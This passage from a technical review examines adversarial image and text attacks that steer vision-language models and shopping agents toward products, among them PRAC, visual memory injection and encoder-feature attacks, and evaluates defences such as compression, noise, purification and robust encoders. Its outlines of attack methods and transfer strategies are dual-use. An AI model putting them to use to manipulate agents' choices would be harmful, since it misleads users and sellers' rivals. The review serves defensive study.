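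Nestaas and colleagues note that models favour text that closely matches the user's request, which conventional search optimisation encourages website owners to write. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may benefit even if the claim is false, and a filter can't catch this without checking whether the claim is true. Limiting the size of an edit doesn't solve the problem. *C3H* (2026), which studies sellers who edit both a product's text and its photo, requires that both stay close to the originals, that the product stay in its category, and that the text and photo match. Changing "water-resistant" to "waterproof" could meet all of these requirements even if the product isn't waterproof.

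### How these routes compare with pixel attacks

| Route | What the attacker needs | What a person can see | Tests on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a page | Control of the text, and for the strongest methods repeated queries | Ordinary prose, or nothing if the text is hidden | Worked on several |
| Edited photo | An image editor, and for further gains another model as judge | The whole change, though not that it is an edit | Worked on several |
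| Note in memory | A user who clicks a link | A note in the assistant's settings | Attempts seen, effect unmeasured |
| GhostPrompt | Weights of the target or a related model | A nonsensical string in the prompt | None reported |
| Faint pixel change | Weights of the target or a related model | Little or nothing | Mixed, mostly on other goals |

The main advantage of the pixel attacks is that a person who inspects the page finds nothing wrong. These attacks can also be much stronger than visible words if the attacker has the model's weights. In Seip and Hein's comparison, PRAC was much stronger than text printed on the photo.

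The advantage shrinks when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares earlier attacks that alter a picture so that a model reports seeing a chosen line of text. The best attack, developed on a group of open models, succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-4o, 42% on Gemini 2.5, 12% on GPT-5 and never on Claude 4.5. These rates include fairly loose matches, and a model that reports a line of text may not recommend a product because of it.

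An attacker can also combine text and image changes. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) describes a publisher who, without access to the agent's model, visibly edits a listing's text and alters its image too faintly for a shopper to notice. More than half of the altered images changed what a model recognized, for example from an apple to an orange, and the combination steered agents better than either change alone.

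## Which deployed systems are exposed

An altered photo can cost someone money only if several steps succeed. The attacker makes the image using a model that anyone can download, publishes it, and waits for a user to upload it or for an agent to capture it in a screenshot. The alteration has to survive any resizing and compression. It then has to change the deployed model's answer, and somebody has to act on that answer. Researchers have tested some of these steps and assumed that the others would succeed.

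| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Make the image | Works on many open models |
| Publish it | Assumed |
| Reach a user or a screenshot | Assumed |
| Survive resizing and compression | Compression tested, with poor results for the attacker |
| Change the answer | Works well on the model used to make the image, unevenly on others |
| Lead to a purchase or other decision | Assumed |

Schlarmann and Hein suggest that an attacker could spread images through social media or stock photo sites. For some of their tests, they chose striking but little-known landmarks because people who see such a photo might ask a chatbot where the landmark is. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens. Seip and Hein assume that a seller can upload a photo to a trusted shop, so an agent that only visits trusted websites would still be exposed.

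JPEG compression is a serious obstacle to the attack. Seip and Hein saved their altered photos as PNG files, which keep every pixel value, but websites often convert uploads to JPEG, which discards fine detail. At JPEG quality 90, a mild setting, Qwen3-VL's rate of selecting the attacker's product fell from 93.3% to 26.3%, compared with 19.5% for unaltered photos. Seip and Hein also tested blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not resizing.

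Suppose agents view a product 10,000 times and 5% of those views come from agents running Qwen3-VL (both figures are invented). The attack would add about 370 selections without compression and about 34 at JPEG quality 90.

It is also uncertain whether a hijacked model's output would affect users. The webshop trials stopped when the agent chose a product, and the chat experiments had no real users asking for advice. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which opinionated AI writing influenced people's views, but they leave it to later work to test whether users find the answers to altered images plausible and persuasive.

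### Products built on open models

Exposure depends most on the attacker's access to the model. If a company runs an open model unchanged, an attacker can develop the attack on an identical copy. Moving to a newer open model may not help much. Seip and Hein also attacked Qwen3.5, where they could target only every fourth layer because the others don't use the attention mechanism that PRAC manipulates. The agent still chose their product 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 23% to 25% for clean photos.

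Many companies fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. To imitate this, Seip and Hein made photos using a base model and tested them on four fine-tuned versions of that model. Each cell gives the selection success rate in per cent, first with the detailed prompts that ask for reasoning and then with the action-only prompts.

| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Clean photo | PRAC on the base model | PRAC on the fine-tuned model |
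|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 20.9 / 19.8 | 94.4 / 80.8 | 93.3 / 80.0 |
| SEA-LION | Qwen3-VL | 19.7 / 20.2 | 94.4 / 80.8 | 94.0 / 82.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 20.4 / 20.0 | 94.4 / 80.8 | 57.8 / 35.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 22.0 / 22.2 | 78.8 / 78.1 | 79.2 / 80.7 |

On three of the four models, fine-tuning made almost no difference. On Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the rate fell by 37 points with reasoning and 46 without, though it stayed above the clean rate. Seip and Hein conclude that the outcome depends on how much fine-tuning alters the base model. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the weights changed, and one exception is not enough evidence to establish it.

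The choice of models also limits what the test can show about shopping agents. PEARL is for multimodal reasoning, SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and Cosmos-Reason2 for reasoning about the physical world. Training a model on thousands of screenshots and clicks changes the behaviour that PRAC exploits, so the attack might weaken further. Seip and Hein name Browser Use and Yutori's Navigator as models trained for this kind of work but did not test the photos on either.

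Visual Memory Injection also transferred to fine-tuned models. Schlarmann and Hein made images that lead Qwen3-VL to give the GameStop recommendation, then tested them on SEA-LION and QoQ-Med3, a medical model. They report success rates similar to those on Qwen3-VL, but only for this recommendation and a set of 20 photos.

A listing shows the same photo to every visitor, and the seller usually can't know which base model a shopper's agent uses, so a photo that works on several models is valuable to the seller. Seip and Hein therefore designed single photos to work on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL at once, averaging the gradients from the three models and running three times as many search steps. Compared with photos made for one model, these lost 5 to 7 points on Qwen and 21 to 24 on Kimi, but they still worked most of the time on all three models.

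On the fine-tuned model SEA-LION, the selection rate for the shared photos was 5 to 7 points lower than for photos made for one model. On GLM-4.6V-FDM, also fine-tuned, it was 16 to 18 points lower, at 63% to 66%. The paper's claim that the gap on fine-tuned versions is only a few points is therefore roughly true for SEA-LION but not for GLM-4.6V-FDM.

### Changing what a closed model favours

Seip and Hein also tested the shared photos on two closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. They chose these two because both are among the smallest closed models available, and so probably the closest in size to the models they had attacked. The table gives selection success rates as percentages.

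| Model | Photo | General prompt | Detailed, with reasoning | Action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Clean | 21.0 | 23.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | PRAC | 25.0 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Clean | 20.9 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | PRAC | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.6 |

The altered photos did slightly better than clean ones on Gemini and slightly worse on GPT. Even if the gain on Gemini is real, it is at most one extra selection in 25 page views. The test didn't include the larger models that Google and OpenAI sell.

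Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o. Their images meant to produce negative answers had almost no effect, and those meant to produce positive answers lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%. The paper's average transfer rates of 39% for positive and 33% for negative answers exclude GPT-4o. Including it lowers them to about 35% and 28%.

Zhang and colleagues' images designed to produce neutral answers seem to have done better, raising the neutral share on GPT-4o from 67% to 83%. But this could be a side effect of damage to the image, since a picture that is harder to make out might get a blander description. The researchers also tried ten saved versions of each altered image and kept the most successful one, which tends to make transfer look better than it is.

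A rough calculation shows why an image can work so well on one model and fail on another. As explained earlier, an attacker can shift a model's log-odds by at most about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, by pushing each colour value in the direction that helps on that model. On a second model with sensitivities $g'_i$, the same changes produce a shift of about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i g'_i \,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = (2a - 1)\,\varepsilon \sum_i |g'_i|$$

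Here $a$ is the share of the second model's total sensitivity for which the two models agree on which direction helps the attack. The attack keeps its full strength if they always agree, but the helpful and harmful changes cancel if they agree half the time. In the earlier beach example, the attacker needed a shift of 3 and could achieve at most 3.2. With 55% agreement, that maximum would fall to 0.32.

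For most pixels, the same change presumably helps the attack on both a base model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it, but for two unrelated models the helpful changes may match hardly more often than chance. Optimising an image against several models at once favours changes that help on all of them, which improves the attacker's chance of success on an unfamiliar model but does not guarantee it.

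*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) had found a similar pattern for jailbreaks in tests of more than 40 open models. The jailbreak images rarely worked on models other than the ones used to make them, unless the models were nearly identical, such as two checkpoints from the same training run.

### Changing what a closed model sees

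Closed models are much easier to fool about what a picture shows. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which makes a model describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one it was given. At each step, the attacker crops a random part of the altered image, resizes it, and moves its features closer to those of the target picture. The random crops spread recognisable details of the target across the image. Earlier attacks often lacked such details, and closed models ignored or misread the changes. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, without access to their weights.

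Later work, including *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), has tried to improve this kind of transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack, VISTA, that looks for the parts of a picture where changes will have the most effect. It hides one region at a time, asks a model about the picture, and scores the region with a weighted average of four measurements. The largest weight goes to how much a neutral description changes when the region is hidden. The other three measurements are how readily the model accepts a suggestion that the target object is present, how readily it follows a prompt that pushes it towards the target, and how far the description moves from the original content to the target.

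VISTA then allows larger pixel changes in the regions with high scores. It computes those changes on a group of public models, including CLIP and parts of Qwen-VL and InternVL, so the attacker does not need the victim's weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they scored the regions by querying the victim model, and up to 93% when they scored them with an open model and never queried the victim. They kept the altered images above 30 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, which means a typical change of at most about 8 levels out of 255 per colour value.

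These are the highest rates they obtained, and attacks on closed models have been less successful in other tests. In the comparison described earlier, where the goal was to make a model report a chosen line of text, even the best attack seldom worked on GPT-5 and never worked on Claude 4.5. An exact line is probably harder to convey than the general content of a scene. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used another task, in which a model judges whether a picture and a caption match after the attacker has altered both. The small GPT-5 models resisted this attack better than the small GPT-4.1 models. A closed model's robustness therefore depends a great deal on the attacker's goal.

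### Why seeing and favouring differ

Preference attacks may transfer to private models less readily than misdescription attacks. Any good vision encoder has to distinguish a tank from an ambulance, so image changes that make a tank resemble an ambulance to several public encoders may well do the same to a private one. Whether an agent chooses a T-shirt, however, depends on how its language model weighs the photo against the rival products and the shopper's request. PRAC manipulates this weighing through the attention heads of particular models, and another model's heads may respond quite differently.

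Seip and Hein tested AgentAttack, an earlier method that uses a public encoder more directly. It changes a product photo so that its CLIP embedding is close to that of a flattering description. This didn't make agents more likely to choose the product. Across their four open models, agents chose the altered photos 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for clean photos.

Preference hijacking also requires the answer to fit the picture, so a wrong description does not qualify. If a user uploads a photo of a beach and the model describes a bedroom, the user will notice. A seller would also gain nothing if an agent shopping for a T-shirt mistook the product for a lamp.

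But the two kinds of attack can overlap. Cherep and colleagues found that visibly better photos made closed models much more likely to choose a product. An attacker could use such a photo as the target for M-Attack and try to make the product's ordinary photo look like it to the model. The attack would have to convey differences in lighting or setting, which are subtler than the difference between two objects. The attack on web agents described earlier, which combined edited text with faint image changes, also influenced choices without access to the agent's model. PRAC's poor transfer therefore doesn't show that closed models are safe from every image-based attack on their preferences.

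### Models that share a vision encoder

Some attackers may need only one part of a model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, ignored the language model and changed a picture until its encoder features resembled those of a target picture:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(v(x_{\text{adv}}),\, v(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the vision encoder and $D$ is the mean squared difference between the two sets of features. If the features matched perfectly, any language model connected to that encoder would receive the same information as it would from the target picture.

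Creating an image using only the encoder also takes much less compute. The encoder has only 2% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, this method took about 100 seconds to create an image, while a search through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

In the test, 1,000 photographs were paired at random with target pictures, so the attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Another language model judged whether the description matched the target. The table gives the success rate in per cent at three pixel budgets.

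| Pixel budget | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13/255 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| About 26/255 | 47.1 | 27.7 | 20.9 | 1.6 |
| 51/255 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 1.6 |

When the goal was only to make the description wrong, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge would rate two descriptions of the same clean photo as different, so some of these successes may come from ordinary variation. Even so, disrupting a description was far easier than choosing its content.

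Researchers in the preference hijacking paper argue that an attacker could use an open model to make an image, then use that image against any system with the same encoder. Their example is Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, which they say shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter version. But they tested each image only on the model whose encoder they had used to make it, and they leave transfer between different designs to later work.

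The argument also requires the two encoders to have the same weights. This is likely if a developer connects a public encoder to a new language model and leaves the encoder frozen, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaVA. Further training changes the weights, even if the encoder keeps the same name and design. An outsider may not know whether the developer of a closed product trained the encoder further.

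### The advantage of testing images first

Attackers can test images privately and publish only the ones that work (Schlarmann and Hein; Seip and Hein). How much this helps them depends on which model they can test the images on.

Suppose 30% of an attacker's images work on an open base model. Of these, 80% also work on a company's private fine-tuned version, compared with 5% of the images that fail on the base model. These figures are invented. An untested image then works on the company's model with a probability of

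$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.275$$

An image that passes the test on the base model works with probability 0.8. The test nearly triples the attacker's success rate and requires no queries to the company, so the company has no record of failed attempts to investigate.

For an unrelated closed model, success on an open model may reveal very little, so the attacker has to test on the service itself. If each image independently has a probability $p$ of working, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

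$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 59 images if $p$ is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. Testing on the service costs more, and the provider might notice the repeated queries.

The attacker could also mistake luck for success, since an agent choosing among five products will often pick the attacker's product anyway. If 40 altered photos have no effect, and each has a 20% chance of being selected in each of 25 trials, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be selected 10 or more times, an apparent success rate of at least 40%. The attacker would have to test that photo again on new pages to find out whether it works.

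### Real use and developers' tests

The pixel-attack studies covered here are laboratory experiments, and none documents an attack on a real shopper or chatbot user. There is better evidence that people want to exert this kind of influence. Microsoft found companies trying to plant favourable notes in assistants' memories. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Recorded Future on people who used generative AI to rewrite legitimate news with a political slant. Both cases involved text, which is easier to produce than an altered image and doesn't require a copy of the victim's model.

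A pixel attack would be hard to spot in ordinary use, because the agent still buys the kind of product the shopper asked for. An investigator would need to know how often the agent chose that product before the seller changed the photo. Without the original photo, the investigator could run the agent many times on the published photo and on a recompressed copy. It would be suspicious if the agent chose the product much less often with the copy, though compression can also remove details that legitimately make a product appealing.

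To measure this risk, developers need a different test from the usual ones for prompt injection. Seip and Hein mention WASP and OS-Harm, two agent benchmarks that cover injected instructions and general misbehaviour. A hijacked agent can buy one suitable T-shirt instead of another without following an instruction on the page or doing anything forbidden, so a low rate of successful prompt injections would not show that an agent's recommendations are stable.

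A suitable test would compare how often an agent chooses a product when shown its original photo and when shown an altered one, while varying the product's position and its rivals. For a chatbot, the developer could compare the final recommendations in conversations that differ only in whether the image was altered. Developers of closed models are well placed to run these tests because they can attack their own weights directly, while outside researchers have to rely on attacks transferring from other models. The results would show whether closed models resist these attacks or are protected only because their weights are secret.

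## Defences that transform the image or harden the model

A company that runs a model can alter every image before the model processes it, or train the model so that small pixel changes have less effect. Published tests show that both approaches can weaken image attacks, but few of those tests measured the slanted free-text answers that a victim of preference hijacking would read. Most measured wrong captions, forbidden replies or multiple-choice answers.

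### Compression, rescaling and noise

An attacker's search settles on exact pixel values, so a defender can try to disturb them. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings. If a perturbation adds a fine pattern of strength 7 to a block that had none, and the step size is 20, the strength rounds to zero. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so a value raised by 16 and a neighbour lowered by 16 cancel out. Adding noise shifts every colour value by a random amount.

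Lan and colleagues tried all three on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the choice rate in per cent, then the share of the attack's shift that the treatment removed:

$$\frac{A_0 - A_d}{A_0 - C_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the choice rate with the altered picture, $A_d$ is the rate after the defence, and $C_0$ is the rate with the clean, untreated picture. For JPEG at quality 80 on the city photograph, this is (74.1 − 48.2) / (74.1 − 18.5), or 47%. The weaker and stronger noise had standard deviations of 15 and 40 levels out of 255 for the city, and 20 and 100 for the landscapes.

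| Treatment | City, faint change | Landscapes, patch | Landscapes, border |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 48.2 (47%) | 40.0 (30%) | 41.7 (47%) |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 29.6 (80%) | 35.0 (60%) | 33.3 (80%) |
| Shrinking to half size | 31.5 (77%) | 36.7 (50%) | 38.3 (60%) |
| Enlarging to double size | 61.1 (23%) | 43.3 (10%) | 46.7 (27%) |
| Weaker noise | 42.6 (57%) | 41.7 (20%) | 41.7 (47%) |
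| Stronger noise | 20.4 (97%) | 38.3 (40%) | 35.0 (73%) |
| Clean picture, untreated | 18.5 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Enlarging the picture helps least, probably because LLaVA resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which largely undoes the change. The strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 40, brings the city result almost back to the clean rate, but it moves about a third of the colour values by more than 40 levels, which is two and a half times the attacker's pixel budget. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger settings remove more visual detail, but they don't measure how much worse the model gets at answering ordinary questions.

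Patches and borders survive noise better than faint changes do. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 leaves 60% of the patch's shift and 27% of the border's, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 40 leaves 3% of the faint attack's. The attacker can give a patch or border strong contrasts, which random noise doesn't easily hide. The attacks differ less under compression, and the border loses the same shares of its shift as the faint change at both quality settings. The patch's figures are rough, because its whole shift consists of ten answers out of 60.

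These results leave out the patch's main effect, which was on LLaVA's written replies. Lan and colleagues report only choice rates for the defences, so the replies may have stayed just as critical after compression.

### Why random noise disrupts an optimised change

It isn't obvious that noise should work at all. With the sensitivity of 0.0003 from the earlier linear estimate, a perturbation of 8/255 shifts the log-odds by 3.2, because all its pushes help the attacker. Random noise pushes in both directions, so its effects mostly cancel. Noise five times as strong would typically shift the log-odds by only

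$$\frac{40}{255} \times 0.0003 \times \sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 0.03$$

Noise weakens the attack more than this estimate predicts, because a real network isn't linear. Noise changes the network's sensitivities to the pixels, so a direction that helped the attacker at one set of pixel values may do nothing at another.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured this instability by comparing the features of an altered picture with those of the clean original, after the projection that passes them to the language model. With LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, adding noise to the altered picture partly restored its features, raising their similarity to the original's from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise changed the features of clean pictures much less, which explains why the model could still describe those pictures well.

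In tests by Malik and colleagues, adding noise raised an ordinary LLaVA's captioning and question-answering scores under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models. The improvement held when the attacker knew that the defender was adding noise, but the researchers say it doesn't extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The attacks made captions and answers wrong, so the tests don't show how well noise removes a slant.

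### Product photos on a shop page

Seip and Hein measured how similar treatments affect an agent's choices. The table gives selection success rates in per cent for PRAC with the general prompt. The noise figures are standard deviations in levels out of 255.

| Treatment | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 82.5 | 97.7 | 75.4 |
| Noise, 2 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 | 66.2 |
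| Noise, 4 | 50.7 | 31.6 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| Noise, 8 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| Mild blur | 58.1 | 55.1 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Stronger blur | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| Darkening by 15 levels | 89.3 | 78.0 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| Clean photo, untreated | 19.5 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 21.6 |

PRAC is more sensitive to noise than the city attack. Noise of 8 levels removed nearly all of PRAC's effect, while noise of 15 levels removed only 57% of the shift on the city photograph. This may be partly because PRAC had half the pixel budget, but the models and tasks also differ. The effect can vanish abruptly as noise increases. Kimi-VL chose the attacker's product 94.9% of the time with noise of 2 levels and 25.1% with noise of 4.

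Seip and Hein doubt that these treatments are practical, partly because every treatment that works changes some colour values by far more than the 8 levels allowed to the attacker. JPEG compression at quality 90, for example, changes at least one value by about 89 levels. But the largest change is a poor measure of how much a treatment degrades a photo. Darkening the whole photo by 15 levels also exceeds the attacker's limit, yet it barely weakens the attack. Few people would notice JPEG compression at quality 90, even if it greatly changed a handful of pixels along sharp edges.

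Their other, more serious concern is that an agent has to read small text and find buttons, so a treatment that blurs the screen could make it misread a price. They leave open how large this loss would be. It probably depends on who applies the treatment. A shop can compress sellers' photos on upload, and the browser will still draw names and prices sharply. An agent's developer usually receives a finished screenshot that combines photos and text, so the treatment would affect both.

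Attackers can recover part of the effect that a defence removes by designing the image for that defence. In Seip and Hein's test, this raised the average selection rate under JPEG compression at quality 75 from 22.6% to 41.3%.

### Purifying an image with a diffusion model

Purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. The generator is a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy pictures into natural-looking ones. In the first step, the defender mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $z$:

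$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z$$

The number $\bar\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. If it is 0.8 and colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, or about 57 of the usual 255 levels, while a perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to about 14. The noise largely masks the perturbation, and the generator is unlikely to restore it. Some real detail is also lost, and the generator has to fill it in from what it has learned about other pictures.

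Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, DiffPure, along with compression and noise, on images meant to make MiniGPT-4's answers positive or negative. They repeated the tests with a visible patch. This is closer to a test of preference hijacking than most, because they measured the tone of the answers. Each cell gives the percentage of positive answers under the positive attack, then the percentage of negative answers under the negative attack.

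| Treatment | Faint change | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 33 | 54 / 33 |
| JPEG | 23 / 10 | 52 / 26 |
| Noise | 66 / 32 | 55 / 32 |
| DiffPure | 23 / 11 | 25 / 18 |
| Clean picture, untreated | 18 / 16 | 18 / 16 |

JPEG and DiffPure bring the faint attacks close to or below the clean rates. Only DiffPure does much against the positive patch. Zhang and colleagues write that all three treatments block the faint attack, but their figures for noise contradict this. With noise, the negative attack hardly changes and the positive one rises from 44% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues don't give the strength of the noise, so it may have been too weak to matter, though this wouldn't explain the rise.

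DiffPure works best on pictures that resemble the ones its generator learned from. Zhang and colleagues warn that other kinds of picture may require retraining. Screenshots are a hard case because a generator that fills in plausible detail could turn a 3 into an 8. Seip and Hein also argue that purifying every screenshot would slow an agent too much, and note that the method is untested on screens. Neither group measured the delay or the loss of accuracy.

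### Detecting an altered image

A defender can also look for altered images and reject them. Flipping or compressing an ordinary image should leave its encoder features fairly similar, but an optimised image's features may change a lot. Zhang and colleagues compared each image's features with those of six edited versions, and the table gives the average similarity.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | Altered pictures |
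|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.496 | 0.310 |
| LLaVA | 0.452 | 0.396 |

On LLaVA, the gap between the averages is much smaller than the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.17 for clean pictures and 0.15 for altered ones. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would be little better than guessing, catching about 57% of altered pictures and wrongly flagging about 44% of clean ones.

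A single well-chosen edit, such as mirroring the picture, can work much better. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity between a picture and its mirror image averaged 0.990 for clean pictures (standard deviation 0.007) and 0.706 for altered ones (standard deviation 0.122). Under the same rough assumption, a threshold of 0.97 would catch about 98% of altered pictures and wrongly flag about 0.2% of clean ones.

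Even that could be too many false alarms. If one photo in 10,000 on a shopping site is altered, the detector would flag about 20 unaltered photos for each altered one. The test pictures also allowed changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, four times PRAC's limit, and fainter changes may be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues report only average similarities, with no detection or false-alarm rates.

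### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Instead of cleaning each picture, a developer can train the vision encoder to give nearly the same features whether or not someone has altered the picture. FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, does this by fine-tuning CLIP. In the notation of *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), its objective is

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| g_{\omega_{\text{CLIP}}}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) \big\|_2^2$$

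The function $g_{\omega_{\text{CLIP}}}$ is the original encoder and $g_\omega$ is the encoder being trained. For each picture $x_i$, the inner step finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that moves the features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean picture. The outer step adjusts the weights $\omega$ to reduce that distance. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match perturbed pictures with the right labels. According to *Robustness in Both Domains*, TeCoA worked poorly on classification tasks outside its training data and made multimodal models worse. FARE needs no labels, and its encoder stays close to CLIP's original features, so a developer can put it into an existing model without retraining the language model.

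*Robust CLIP* recommends FARE for practical use, arguing that most users won't give up normal performance for robustness. But Malik and colleagues found that FARE noticeably reduced normal performance when they retrained it for LLaVA-1.5's image size. The table shows their results on clean images and under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255. CIDEr, the caption score, measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

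| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Reading text, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

FARE and Sim-CLIP, a similar method, lose more accuracy on questions about text in pictures than on questions overall. FARE loses about 12 points on text questions and 6 overall. This matters for a shopping agent, which has to read names and prices from the screen.

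AdvXLCLIP-L does better because its developers built in resistance during the encoder's original training on a huge collection of pictures and captions, rather than afterwards. Malik and colleagues attribute the gain to training on pictures and text together, and argue that training on many pictures alone is not enough. Their evidence for the second point is weak because the picture-only encoders they tested were trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its type.

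Training the projection and the language model on altered pictures as well raised AdvXLCLIP-L's accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced performance to zero. A language model apparently can't learn to ignore changes that have already scrambled the features it receives.

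Most other successors to FARE still fine-tune CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses better text to guide training and tests the encoder on classifying images from unfamiliar datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains two encoders with different objectives, has them learn from each other, and merges their weights. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports modest gains over FARE at 8/255, of 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 on question answering.

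These methods aim to preserve what a picture shows, and preference hijacking can succeed without changing that. In their closest test to preference hijacking, Malik and colleagues used a targeted attack to try to force one of three chosen captions on each of 25 pictures. The attack succeeded nearly every time with ordinary CLIP and most of the time with FARE at 8/255, but AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted it. Their hardened models also produced much less toxic text when attacked with jailbreak images, although they had not been trained against jailbreaks. Resistance may therefore carry over to preference attacks.

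But the strongest attack cut AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score by more than half, so an attacker can still substantially change what the language model receives. Shifting the model from one plausible opinion to another may be easier than making it produce a chosen caption. Phi also used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for its faint images, twice the largest budget in these tests. A direct test would run Phi against LLaVA with each of these encoders and grade the written answers.

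Newer models may need more extensive hardening. *Robust CLIP* suggests applying FARE after a multimodal model has finished training, which would suit developers who also train the encoder. But FARE's objective as written covers only the encoder's output, and Qwen3-VL also passes features from three depths of its encoder to the language model. A developer would presumably have to protect those intermediate features too.

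Adversarial training requires a new attack for every update, and Lan and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to be practical for multimodal models. But Malik and colleagues completed it for a model with 7 billion parameters, using three attack steps per update. A developer also needs to do this training only once, whereas purification requires extra computation for every image.

### What certified smoothing can guarantee

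The defences so far have only test results to support them. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019, offers a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability $p$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma F^{-1}(p)$$

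can stop it from being the most common. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

With noise of 40 levels and an answer that comes up 99% of the time, $R$ is about 93 levels. A perturbation that changes all 338,688 colour values of LLaVA's input by 16 levels has a length of about 9,300, so the guarantee covers only a hundredth of the length Phi's budget allows. A product photo in Seip and Hein's webshop has only about 104,000 colour values and its budget is half Phi's, but the perturbation can still be about 28 times $R$.

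An attack outside the guarantee can still fail. Noise of 40 levels brought Phi's city result almost back to the clean rate, even though the guarantee doesn't cover a change that large. The bound has to hold for every possible perturbation, including ones no attacker has found.

Lan and colleagues argue against certified defences without testing them. They object to the amount of computation, the assumption that perturbations are small, and the need for a fixed set of possible answers. The last objection is strong for written descriptions, because the model would rarely describe two copies of the image in the same words. It is weaker for an agent that must choose one of five products, because the defender can count how many copies lead to each choice. But each decision would then need many passes through the model.

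### What a fair test of a defence has to report

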